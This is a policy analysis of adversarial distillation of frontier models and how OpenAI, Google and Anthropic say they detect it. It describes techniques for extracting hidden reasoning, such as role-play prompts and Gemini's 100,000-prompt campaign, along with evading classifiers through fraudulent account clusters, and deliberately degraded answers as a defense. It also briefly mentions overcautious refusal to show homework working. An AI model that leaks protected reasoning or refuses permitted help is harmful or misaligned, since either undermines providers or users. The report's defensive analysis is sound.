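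Qian lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists as customers. Tech Planet describes small businesses and individuals who use too few tokens to justify a ChatGPT subscription at about 140 yuan a month. A transfer station sells them a million tokens for a few yuan. The founder of one relay platform claimed 1.7 million registered users within a week of its launch in May 2026, but the platform was giving away tokens, so many may have signed up only for the offer. The House committee reported that the top listings for Claude on the shopping site Taobao showed 50,000 transactions as of June 2025.

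Most of these people break the providers' access rules, but few are likely to be training a competing model. Relay use would be strong evidence of distillation only if distillers used relays much more often than other Chinese customers. Suppose that 99% of distillers in China reach Claude through a relay, that 90% of ordinary users there do too, and that one user in 1,000 is a distiller. The chance that a given relay user is a distiller is then only about 1.1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any population in which nearly everyone needs a relay. To identify a distiller, the provider needs other evidence, such as thousands of prompts that follow one template.

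Ordinary use may also supply distillers with data. A relay can read everything that passes through it, so its operator can save the prompts and answers and sell them. Records from coding assistants would be especially valuable, since they contain real programming problems, the model's attempts and signs of which solutions worked. Several Chinese developers have said that operators make their money from these records rather than from selling access. Qian could not verify how common the practice is or who buys the records. The Ministry of State Security also says that some relays sell users' data to model companies for training. A company that bought such records could train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests, and the requests in Anthropic's logs would all have come from people doing their own work.

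## How OpenAI said it detects and blocks distillation

In its February 2026 memo, OpenAI also told the House committee that it trains its models not to reveal their reasoning traces, uses rules and classifiers to flag suspicious activity, and monitors in real time for requests to rank answers. Staff review some cases by hand, and OpenAI bans accounts that break its rules. Published accounts of the memo don't cover how well these measures worked, but OpenAI reported measured results for newer defenses that autumn.

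News coverage focused on the accusation. Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026), a short item from February 16, reported that OpenAI had told Congress DeepSeek used unauthorized distillation to improve its models. It added that US companies were strengthening their defenses against what they consider Chinese piracy, but described no technical method. Its only example concerned copyright rather than distillation. Disney had sent a cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accusing it of training an AI model on copyrighted characters.

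### Training models to withhold their reasoning

OpenAI hides reasoning traces from customers, but a customer can try to get the model to repeat its trace in the answer. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for leading AI developers, describes how distillers do this with a prompt that sets a scene and dictates the form of the answer. For example, a distiller might tell the model to play a tutor who writes out every thought while solving a physics problem. OpenAI trains its models to solve the problem without exposing the trace.

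This defense works without any information about the customer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that a relay can hide who is asking but still has to deliver the prompt to the model. A model that refuses to reveal its trace will therefore also refuse an anonymous customer of a transfer station.

The training isn't fully reliable, and CNAS says prompts can still trick US models into revealing their reasoning. It is unclear how often this has happened. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) said in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden traces. In 2025, OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had extracted its models' reasoning, but the passage the committee printed doesn't show whether they got the original traces or reconstructions.

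A distiller can also learn from a model's visible output. The Frontier Model Forum describes users who submit their own reasoning for correction, or ask the model to grade an answer and explain the grade. For example, if a student model writes a proof about all whole numbers and the teacher model replies that step four works only for even ones, the student can learn from the correction without seeing the teacher's reasoning trace.

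Honest customers lose a way to check the model's work. If an engineer gets a wrong figure for the load on a beam, a summary may leave out the step where the calculation failed. A model trained to be too cautious might also refuse to show a pupil the working for a homework problem.

### Flagging suspicious accounts

Distillation is easier to recognize from many requests than from one. OpenAI looks for patterns with heuristics (simple rules) and classifiers (models trained to separate suspicious activity from ordinary activity). A rule might flag any account that sends 5,000 prompts a day with the same opening paragraph. A classifier can combine signs that wouldn't justify action alone, such as a week-old account, a payment card from a different country than the network address, and a switch to a new model on the day of its release.

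OpenAI looks for customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning, or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

These methods work best against a careless distiller. A fixed template is easy to spot, but a distiller can use a cheap model to reword every prompt and can keep the volume on each account low. The totals Anthropic published in February average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an office worker sending 30 prompts a day would reach in about a month.

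OpenAI also can't see everything customers do with its models. When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, the request may go to the platform rather than the model's developer. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud business promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it offers.

Customers do most of these things for legitimate reasons too. For example, a company that makes hospital software might generate synthetic data, such as 50,000 invented patient records, to test a program without exposing real patients. Mahmood, citing the memo, told the House committee that the wish to allow permitted distillation makes the ban harder to enforce.

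Forbidden distillation may also be common among American customers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *The distillation panic*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that most startups and research groups with fewer resources than Elon Musk's xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. When Musk was asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly." If Lambert is right, a perfect detector of distillation would flag many ordinary American businesses and laboratories, and OpenAI would still have to decide which ones to act against.

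### Watching for ranking requests

OpenAI monitors in real time for signs that someone is asking its models to rank answers in order to collect data for reinforcement learning. Suppose a student model attempts each of 500 problems eight times, and the teacher model ranks each set of eight answers. One round of training then takes 500 ranking requests, and a hundred rounds take 50,000. If each round can't start until the previous round's rankings are in, the requests will arrive in bursts.

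Quick detection matters more when a developer relies on live rankings than when it collects ordinary answers. A developer that has already collected 50,000 answers can keep training on them after losing its OpenAI account, but one that depends on live rankings has to stop or find another judge. If OpenAI intervenes after ten rounds, it prevents most of the training. Finding the same pattern in the logs a month later may be too late.

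The monitoring misses reinforcement learning that needs no judgment from the teacher model. A short program can check whether a sum is correct, so a developer has no reason to ask GPT-5 about it. CNAS contrasts this with converting a large program into another programming language, where only a very capable model could judge whether every feature still works. Developers are therefore more likely to send ranking requests when they want to train skills that are hard to check.

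A distiller can also compare the teacher's and student's answers itself. In a method the Frontier Model Forum describes, the distiller collects the teacher's answers and trains a separate model, called a discriminator, to tell them from the student's. The distiller then rewards the student for answers that the discriminator classifies as the teacher's. The scoring happens on the distiller's own computers, so OpenAI sees only someone asking questions.

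Many honest customers send ranking requests. The Frontier Model Forum says researchers increasingly use large language models to grade other models' outputs. A school might use GPT-5 to rank 3,000 essays against a marking scheme, and a company might have it pick the better of two replies to each customer's email. If OpenAI blocked such requests automatically, it would interrupt these customers before anyone had looked at their accounts.

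### Why most flags would be wrong

Distillers are probably a tiny fraction of OpenAI's customers, so even an accurate classifier would mostly flag innocent ones. As an illustration with invented figures, take a million accounts, 100 of which are distilling. A classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is 9,999 accounts. The share of flagged accounts that are really distilling is

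$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts belongs to a distiller. If OpenAI banned every flagged account, it would lose about 105 honest customers for each distiller it removed. For half the flags to be correct, OpenAI would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%, and a classifier that strict would probably miss more distillers.

Human review would reduce these errors, but most bans could still be wrong. If reviewers recognized 80% of the flagged distillers and mistook 2% of the flagged honest customers for distillers, OpenAI would ban 76 distillers and 200 honest customers. Reviewing the whole list would also take nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes per account.

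Evidence that connects accounts helps much more. Suppose OpenAI first checks which flagged accounts share a payment card or an unusual prompt template with several others. Of the 95 flagged distillers, 80 do, because one operator runs them. So do 50 of the honest customers, perhaps because they work for the same company. The reviewers then examine only these 130 accounts, which takes about 22 hours. With the same error rates as before, OpenAI bans 64 distillers and one honest customer. However, 36 of the original 100 distillers keep their accounts, and a distiller who works alone from one account is especially likely to be among them.

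The extra check has to use evidence that the classifier didn't use. If the classifier flagged the hospital software company because of its volume, checking the volume again would add nothing. A shared network address is also weak evidence when it belongs to a relay.

### Manual review and bans

A reviewer can notice oddities that nobody trained the classifier to find. Most people would find it strange if an account in a law firm's name asked only for graded solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The reviewer can also ask the customer for an explanation. But neither review nor the classifier can show what the customer does with the answers. Review also reduces customers' privacy, since someone at OpenAI may have to read prompts that contain their confidential work.

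A ban stops an account from collecting more answers but doesn't recover the ones it already has, and relay operators can quickly replace closed accounts. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that the companies accused of distillation presumably knew they were breaking the rules and went ahead because what they expected to lose was trivial compared with what they gained. A ban can hurt an honest customer more than a distiller, because a small business that has built its product on GPT-5 may have nothing to sell on the day OpenAI bans it by mistake.

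Bans may still be useful in court. Sokhansanj explains that breaking a website's terms of service is generally not enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, focusing on whether a person may enter part of a system, not on their purpose. A customer that returns under a false name after OpenAI bans it is in a weaker position, because it may be evading a restriction on access. Sokhansanj thinks this could lead to civil or even criminal liability.

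None of these defenses had ended distillation by February 2026, but they are still useful. A distiller who has to buy accounts, reword prompts and test the answers for tampering spends more money and effort on each usable example, and may collect fewer of them.

### The least protected provider

OpenAI argued in the memo that no company can solve the problem by strengthening only its own defenses, because distillers will move to the provider with the weakest protection. Suppose a developer wants 300,000 solutions to programming problems, and both OpenAI and a smaller US company have models that can write them. If the smaller company blocks only 5% of requests, the developer can send them all there and get 285,000 solutions, whether OpenAI blocks 90% or 99%.

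OpenAI benefits from better defenses in this example because its answers no longer help train a competitor, but the competitor improves just as fast. If the aim is to slow Chinese developers in general, the weakest provider's defenses matter most. IAPS says smaller model companies, cloud platforms and aggregators often lack the expertise to defend themselves.

The argument assumes that one teacher model can replace another. If only OpenAI's newest model could solve the hardest programming problems, the developer couldn't switch to another provider, and OpenAI's defenses would protect that skill until a competitor caught up. The evidence that distillers seek out the provider with the weakest defenses is also limited. The automatic switching that the US agencies described shows that Chinese companies could change providers easily, but not how they chose among them. Testing the claim would require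 matching a fall in one provider's traffic with a rise in another's, which no company can do from its own records.

The least protected model to distill from may be a Chinese one. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled a US model, other Chinese developers can distill from that developer's model. If it is free to download, they don't need an account that anyone could ban. Better defenses at every US company could prevent the first distillation, but they couldn't stop other developers from distilling the resulting model.

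### What OpenAI asked the government to do

OpenAI recommended that the government work with industry to establish "norms and best practices on distillation defenses" (quoted in Mahmood). It also asked the government to close the loopholes that let distillers reach US models through routers, and called for intelligence sharing and limits on distillers' access to US computing power, cloud services and payment services.

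OpenAI had a commercial interest in this. DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers charge no monthly subscription, so distillation could threaten US companies that have invested billions and charge for their best services, according to the Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. Limits on cloud computing would hinder DeepSeek even if it stopped using OpenAI's models. Stricter rules for routers could also help OpenAI, because these services make it easy for customers to switch to a competitor's model. Common standards would cost a small provider proportionately more than a company that already has the staff and software to meet them.

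There is still a good case for some of the requests. An aggregator knows which of its customers sent a query, but CNAS says aggregators have no obligation to tell the model's provider. An intelligence agency may know who runs a relay in Hong Kong, which OpenAI can't learn from its own logs. Companies could also compare evidence with each other, though Toner says, citing private conversations, that their lawyers recommend limiting this to avoid antitrust liability. Such measures would help companies tell distillers from other customers, which could reduce both distillation and wrongful bans.

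The public also has reasons to care about distillation apart from OpenAI's profits. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and IAPS cites research showing that the Chinese military has sought to use DeepSeek's models. But these reasons depend on distillation having made the models substantially better, which Toner told the Senate was unclear from public information.

Outside experts support some of these measures more than others. Sokhansanj favors sharing information and pursuing fraudulent accounts, but opposes giving AI companies new property rights in their models' outputs. Sokhansanj argues that these companies, which have themselves benefited from open-source software, published research and a vast amount of other people's writing, shouldn't gain broad rights to stop others from learning from their models. Toner also supports sharing information, but warned senators that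 policies aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good by restricting how US companies sell their products or taking staff away from detecting Chinese use of AI in cyberattacks.

Closing the router loophole would be difficult. The government could require US aggregators to verify their customers and share information about suspicious ones. That would inconvenience many honest developers, and a determined distiller could still get access through a transfer station or its own relay software. CNAS concludes that regulating this software is impossible because anyone can set up another copy from the public code. Restrictions on payments would also be weak, because customers of transfer stations pay in yuan. The restrictions would have to reach the operators who buy access from US companies.

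Limits on computing and cloud services have the broadest effects beyond distillation. CNAS wants the president to be able to prohibit US companies from providing AI services to designated Chinese developers. Existing export controls may not do this, it says, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat access to a model through an API as a controlled item. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation. But a developer needs a lot of computing power to use millions of collected answers, so IAPS argues, citing Anthropic, that chip controls can limit distillation directly, even when nobody can identify the accounts involved.

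Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put more weight on the company's own defenses when he spoke to reporters in July 2026. According to Semafor, he said it was reasonable for the public to care about national competitiveness, but that "in terms of solving it, ultimately, there is a technical question".

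## Google's report of 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning

Google published a report on distillation on February 12, 2026, the day OpenAI sent its memo to the House committee. The report named no company, but unlike the published accounts of OpenAI's memo, it gave the size of one campaign and quoted an instruction from it.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a report by the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and other people who misuse technology. Most of it is about phishing and malware, but a short part covers adversarial distillation, which Google calls "model extraction" or "distillation attacks". Google said such attempts had increased over the previous year.

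### The case

Google usually shows customers a summary of Gemini's reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. In the campaign Google described, someone sent more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini output its full reasoning. One instruction required the language of Gemini's "thinking content" to be "strictly consistent with the main language of the user input".

The language of the reasoning traces matters because a model may work through a Korean question in English before answering in Korean. A student model trained on those traces can learn to do the same, but if the traces are in Korean, it learns to reason in Korean. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the sender wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English across many kinds of task.

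That is plausible, but the quoted instruction is weak evidence for it. The instruction sets the language of the reasoning and doesn't ask Gemini to reveal anything. Google's quotation starts partway through a sentence, so the request to reveal the trace may have come earlier in the prompt. An honest company that runs a homework helper in Seoul might use the same words so that it could show pupils Gemini's summary of its reasoning in Korean. If 5,000 pupils asked 20 questions each, the company would also send 100,000 prompts on a wide range of subjects. Google presumably had other evidence, such as prompts that followed a template, but it didn't publish any.

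The campaign was also fairly small. Its 100,000 prompts would provide 500 examples of each combination if they were spread evenly over ten languages and 20 kinds of task. If each answer ran to 3,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10 (both invented figures), all the answers would cost $3,000. A university laboratory could afford that, so the number of prompts isn't evidence that a large company was responsible. Eleven days later, Anthropic published a total for three Chinese companies that was about 160 times as large.

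### Acting before the answer goes out

Google wrote that its systems "recognized this attack in real time" and lowered the risk from it, protecting the reasoning traces. A later ban can't protect traces the distiller has already collected. Suppose a distiller sends 10,000 prompts a day for ten days, and Google reviews its logs once a week. By the time Google closes the account, the distiller has 70,000 answers. If an automatic system recognizes the pattern after 500 prompts and then withholds the reasoning, the distiller gets at most 500 traces.

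Real-time recognition also lets a provider act on a single request instead of a whole account. This is useful when the account belongs to a relay, because a ban would cut off the relay's other customers too. Google could withhold Gemini's reasoning from prompts that try to extract it and still answer the relay's homework and translation requests, without knowing who sent any of them. OpenAI gets the same advantage by training its models to withhold their reasoning. A false alarm also does less harm, since an honest customer gets one unhelpful answer instead of losing the account.

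The drawback is that the system has to decide quickly, with less evidence than a reviewer who can compare all 100,000 prompts a week later. The first few prompts of a campaign may look like an ordinary user's.

Google didn't make clear how well the defense worked. "Lowered the risk" is a weaker claim than "stopped", and Google didn't say how early in the campaign its systems recognized the pattern. If Gemini had plainly refused from the start, a careful distiller would have given up long before sending 100,000 prompts. Perhaps the sender submitted everything in bulk without checking the results, or Gemini returned text that looked like a full trace. Some of the prompts may also have worked, and even a 2% success rate would have produced 2,000 traces.

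### Spoiling the training data

Google also mentioned "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance", but did not explain them. The phrase suggests that Google changes the answers it gives to suspected distillers. For example, Gemini could return a vaguer summary, leave out a step or introduce a mistake.

Suppose a distiller collects 10,000 worked solutions to math problems, and Gemini has left a necessary step out of each one but kept the final answer correct. A program that checks only final answers will accept them all. A student model trained on them may learn to state conclusions it can't derive. Wrong final answers would be easier to catch, because the distiller could include some problems whose answers it already knows.

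In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended a similar approach, advising US companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect malicious distillation. This could harm honest customers whom the system mistakes for distillers. A vaguer summary would do them little harm, but a deliberate mistake could do a lot. An engineer might rely on a calculation without noticing that a step is missing, whereas a customer who loses an account knows it and can complain.

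Outsiders can't judge the risk without knowing which of these Google does. Google reported no false-alarm rate and no measurements showing that a student model had become worse. It also left out the campaign's dates and languages, the number of accounts, and the share of prompts that extracted any reasoning. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026), a short announcement of the report, mentions disabling accounts, but as a response to misuse in general.

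### Whom Google blamed

Google attributed the extraction attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. In the announcement, Google called the attempts "a type of corporate espionage". Android Authority, a technology news site, reported that Google declined to name suspects. Google's report mentions DeepSeek only in a list of chatbots that criminals had used to host instructions for installing malware.

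Google's report names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran in its account of government-backed hackers who used Gemini for purposes other than distillation. A North Korean group, for instance, used it to look up defense companies and the salaries for particular technical jobs. The report doesn't attribute the rise in distillation to adversaries based in countries such as China, Russia and North Korea, although some news outlets, including ARY News in *Hackers flooding Gemini AI with prompts to copy model capabilities* (2026), reported that it did. Google wrote that in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-linked hacking groups it tracks, which security researchers call advanced persistent threats.

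ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* first says that advanced persistent threats carried out model extraction, and later that private companies and researchers did so "rather than" those groups. The later statement matches Google's report. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) correctly describes the culprits as commercially motivated, but it attributes the 100,000 prompts to one "session". Google called them a campaign and didn't say how many sessions or accounts were involved.

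Google's wording doesn't rule out Chinese companies either. DeepSeek is a private company, and "all over the world" includes China. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists Gemini models among those that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax distilled. But outsiders can't connect the 100,000 prompts to any of these companies from what Google published in February. The case is evidence that someone tried to extract Gemini's reasoning, but it doesn't strengthen OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek, although the two appeared on the same day.

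Google also mentioned researchers, which widens the range of possible culprits. A university group building a public collection of reasoning examples in Swahili might send much the same prompts as a company building a rival to Gemini. Google wrote that distilling Gemini without permission violates its terms of service, whatever the purpose. That is broader than the ban in its late 2024 API terms, which covered developing competing models.

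### Risk, monitoring and legal action

According to Google, distillation doesn't usually endanger ordinary users, because it doesn't threaten the "confidentiality, availability, or integrity" of AI services. In other words, a distiller doesn't read other people's conversations, take Gemini offline or change what it tells them. The risk falls mainly on the companies that develop models or offer them as a service. For example, Google said, a competitor might copy a model customized for financial analysis, or an adversary might copy a coding model to use it without guardrails. The second case could also harm the public if the adversary used the copy to write malware.

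Hultquist (2026), the Threat Intelligence Group's chief analyst, wrote in Google's newsletter for security managers, *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, that the attacks were concentrated on the leading AI laboratories but would probably spread as other businesses opened their models to customers. Google Cloud sells security services to such businesses, so it has a commercial reason to warn them.

Google advised these businesses to monitor access to their APIs for patterns of extraction. It didn't list the patterns, though its own case suggests that breadth is one of them. For example, if a company offers a model for tax advice, most customers ask about their own circumstances, such as a rented flat or an inheritance. An account that asks 40 questions about each of 200 parts of the tax code looks more like someone building a training set. The account could also belong to an accounting firm testing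 the product before buying it, so the company would need to ask.

Google described distillation as effectively "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft" and said it may respond with takedowns and legal action. It cited no statute and announced no lawsuit. Ars Technica called the theft claim "somewhat loaded" and noted that Google presents itself as both victim and hero in what amounts to a self-assessment. Google would have to identify the person or company responsible whether it alleged theft or a breach of its terms.

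A distiller may be using someone else's account. In the same report, Google described attackers stealing API keys from One API and New API, two relay programs popular with people whose countries restrict access to AI models. The attackers exploit known weaknesses, such as unchanged default passwords, and the keys are resold on a black market. If a distiller used a stolen key, Google's records would identify the victim of the theft, who would also receive the bill.

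### Google's later reports

The next edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on May 11, describes how hackers get large amounts of anonymous access to AI models. It contains no distillation case, but the hackers' methods closely resemble those OpenAI and the US agencies associate with distillers. One group that Google links to China tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts, gets past tests meant to block bots, then cancels the accounts. Another, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

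A pool of accounts may therefore belong to hackers, or to students sharing a subscription, rather than to distillers. The prompts are better evidence of the users' purpose. Hackers in the May report asked Gemini to look for security flaws in internet routers, which is unlikely to have been an attempt to collect general training data.

Google advised other providers to analyze network data associated with services that combine access to several models, which could help them link accounts that use the same relay. In its announcement of the May report, Google said it defends against misuse of Gemini with classifiers, protections within the model and account closures.

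Google's autumn reports focused on automated hacking. The September edition covered criminals and governments that use AI to automate and scale up their attacks, according to Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). Google introduced the November edition in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), warning of a shift to autonomous attacks.

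Late that month, news reports began to describe Gemini as a growing target for distillation. Reuters reported on November 26 that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had started distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, published in early December, describes many Chinese developers making the same move. Google DeepMind was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures, according to a summary of that article, AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026).

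These reports rely on unnamed sources, but they support OpenAI's argument that distillers move to the provider with the weakest defenses. Weak defenses may not be the only reason for the move, since the person who described Moonshot's change to Reuters also said that Google's and Meta's latest models had become attractive substitutes. It is unclear how much useful data the developers have obtained from Gemini. If Google's defenses reliably spoiled that data, developers who test their student models should eventually notice and lose interest.

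## Anthropic's account of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax using Claude

On February 23, 2026, eleven days after OpenAI's memo and Google's report, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), of distilling Claude. Anthropic said they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It gave a separate count for each company.

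| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades, replies on politically sensitive topics | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agents that write code, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fit its product plans |

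Anthropic listed DeepSeek first, although DeepSeek's share is about 1% of the total and MiniMax's is nearly 80%. Nathan Lambert, who responded the same day in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, attributed this to DeepSeek being the Chinese AI company that Americans have heard of.

### What each company asked Claude to do

DeepSeek wanted Claude's reasoning on many kinds of task. Its campaign included prompts that asked Claude to reconstruct the thinking behind a finished answer.

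DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers using rubrics, or marking schemes. A rubric for explaining inflation to a child might give four points for accuracy, four for simple wording and two for a good example. Lambert thought DeepSeek was experimenting with rubrics. He considered it extremely unlikely that Claude was grading answers live during a training run, because DeepSeek had spread its access so widely.

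The most distinctive requests were political. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. This could mean harmless answers or harmless rewordings of the questions, and Lambert took it to mean answers. On that reading, Claude might respond to a question about a jailed writer with a polite reply about Chinese literature in general. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. A US start-up would have little use for such data, so the requests are good evidence that the customer was building a chatbot for China. They aren't evidence that it was DeepSeek in particular, because its Chinese competitors have to avoid the same topics.

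Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted Claude's skill as an agent. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. To fix a bug, it might read an error message, open a file, change a line and run the program again. Moonshot also sought help with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Later, it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

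The three counts are hard to compare because an agent can take many exchanges to finish one task. If a typical task takes 30 steps and each step is an exchange, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges come to about 113,000 tasks. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could cover more tasks than that if each was a self-contained question. The amount of text would still differ greatly. Lambert guessed that Moonshot and MiniMax used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens together.

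Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A legitimate software company might also switch to a better model that quickly, though most would test it first.

In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, Xu (2026) offered an explanation for why Anthropic had named these three. Xu had visited all of them and thought they shared a shortage of good training data. China has no equivalent of the US companies that pay engineers and consultants to write and check examples, and an independent developer can't draw on a parent company's products as Alibaba's or ByteDance's AI teams can. This explanation fits the three developers, but it didn't predict that in September Anthropic (2026) would attribute the largest campaign it had ever measured to Alibaba.

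### Why limits on single accounts catch little

The three counts add up to 16.55 million exchanges, or about 690 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over 30 days each account would have averaged only about 23 exchanges a day.

If Anthropic had limited every account to 20 exchanges a day, the three companies would have needed 27,600 accounts instead of 24,000 to collect the same number of exchanges in the same time. The extra accounts would be a small expense for someone who already buys them by the thousand. The limit would also affect honest programmers, who could reach it in a morning.

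Usage per account varied widely around that average, however. Anthropic said Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. Even if Moonshot had used 1,000, each would have averaged 3,400 exchanges, about five times the overall figure, and the remaining 23,000 accounts would have averaged only about 570. A limit would therefore have caught Moonshot's accounts more often than the others. It would also have caught many honest businesses, since an agent that takes 30 steps per task reaches 3,400 exchanges after about 113 tasks.

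### How Anthropic recognized coordination

Few accounts stood out individually, so Anthropic looked for groups that behaved alike. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which a program divides work among many accounts to get more done, keep going when one fails and avoid detection.

If each account could send five requests a minute, one account would need almost 21 days to send 150,000 requests, while 40 accounts would need 12.5 hours.

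Matching start times are useful evidence because coincidences rarely repeat. If two strangers each start work at a random minute of an eight-hour day, they will start in the same minute about once in 480 days. Two accounts that start in the same minute every day for a week probably have the same operator. But a school class might also start together at nine each morning, and a company might pay for 40 employees' accounts with one card. Synchronized activity and a shared card are therefore good evidence that accounts have a common operator, but we can't infer much from them about what the operator wants.

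Anthropic relied on the prompts for that. It published an approximation of those it had seen, in which the customer tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". A company selling a data-analysis product might legitimately attach the same instruction to every customer question and send it tens of thousands of times, but it would normally use one account or a few. Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

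Anthropic listed three hallmarks of distillation: a huge volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that closely matches what is most valuable for training a model. The last takes judgment to apply, because solved programming problems are valuable for training but are also what programmers want from Claude.

### The network of 20,000 accounts

The three companies reached Claude through commercial relay services, which run on what Anthropic calls "hydra clusters". A cluster spreads its requests over Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude, and its operator replaces each account that Anthropic bans. One proxy network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. In September, Anthropic said that it tries to identify the organization behind relay accounts so that it can act against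 the whole group instead of banning accounts one by one.

Anthropic did not say which of the three companies used the large network, or whether the network's accounts are among the 24,000. If they all are, one operator ran more than 80% of the 24,000. Most of the people using the network's accounts may have had nothing to do with distillation.

Mixing distillation with ordinary traffic also makes the distillation exchanges harder to count. If a network carries 8 million ordinary exchanges and Anthropic's system misclassifies 5% of them as distillation, the count rises by 400,000. That error would hardly change MiniMax's total, but it is more than twice the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Anthropic didn't publish an error rate or explain how it separated the two kinds of traffic.

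### How Anthropic identified the companies

CNAS divides the signs of adversarial distillation into four types: what the prompts ask for, who the account belongs to, where the request comes from, and how the customer behaves over time. A relay can disguise all of these except the prompts. Anthropic attributed all three campaigns to specific companies "with high confidence". It could not have identified the senders from the prompts alone, so the relays must have failed to hide some of the other signs.

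Anthropic named four sources of evidence, including the correlation of network addresses and infrastructure. For example, an account that normally connects through Singapore might connect once from a company's own office. Infrastructure evidence could include a server that handles requests for several accounts.

When companies share a relay, its infrastructure may not show which of them sent a request. Anthropic later found that some accounts in a pool Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking an account to that pool through a server doesn't show that Alibaba sent a particular request. Shared relays may also explain why the three February campaigns looked so similar. CNAS thought the similarity suggested sustained and "possibly coordinated" efforts, but three companies that bought access from the same few sellers would look alike even without coordinating.

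Anthropic's most specific evidence was request metadata. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. It didn't say which details matched. An unusual username that an engineer also uses on a public code-sharing site would be much stronger evidence than a common Chinese name. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the campaign with the company's published product plans.

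In some cases, other companies told Anthropic they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is stronger evidence if they reached that conclusion from their own records than if they started from a list of suspects Anthropic had sent them. Anthropic did not name the companies or say which campaigns they had confirmed.

Tracing accounts to researchers doesn't show whether DeepSeek's management ordered the work. Lambert thought a small team was probably responsible and that much of the company's training staff didn't know about it. OpenAI had also written about DeepSeek "employees". Even so, Anthropic's account makes OpenAI's more believable. Working from its own logs, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek staff used relays to hide while collecting reasoning and grades, the same two uses OpenAI had described to the House committee in 2025.

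Anthropic's post gave mostly conclusions, although it ended by saying the aim was to make the evidence "available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It included no network addresses, dates for DeepSeek's campaign or prompts copied directly from the logs. Without dates, nobody outside Anthropic can work out which DeepSeek model Claude's answers might have helped to train.

### The four defenses

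Anthropic announced four kinds of defense, none of them with results.

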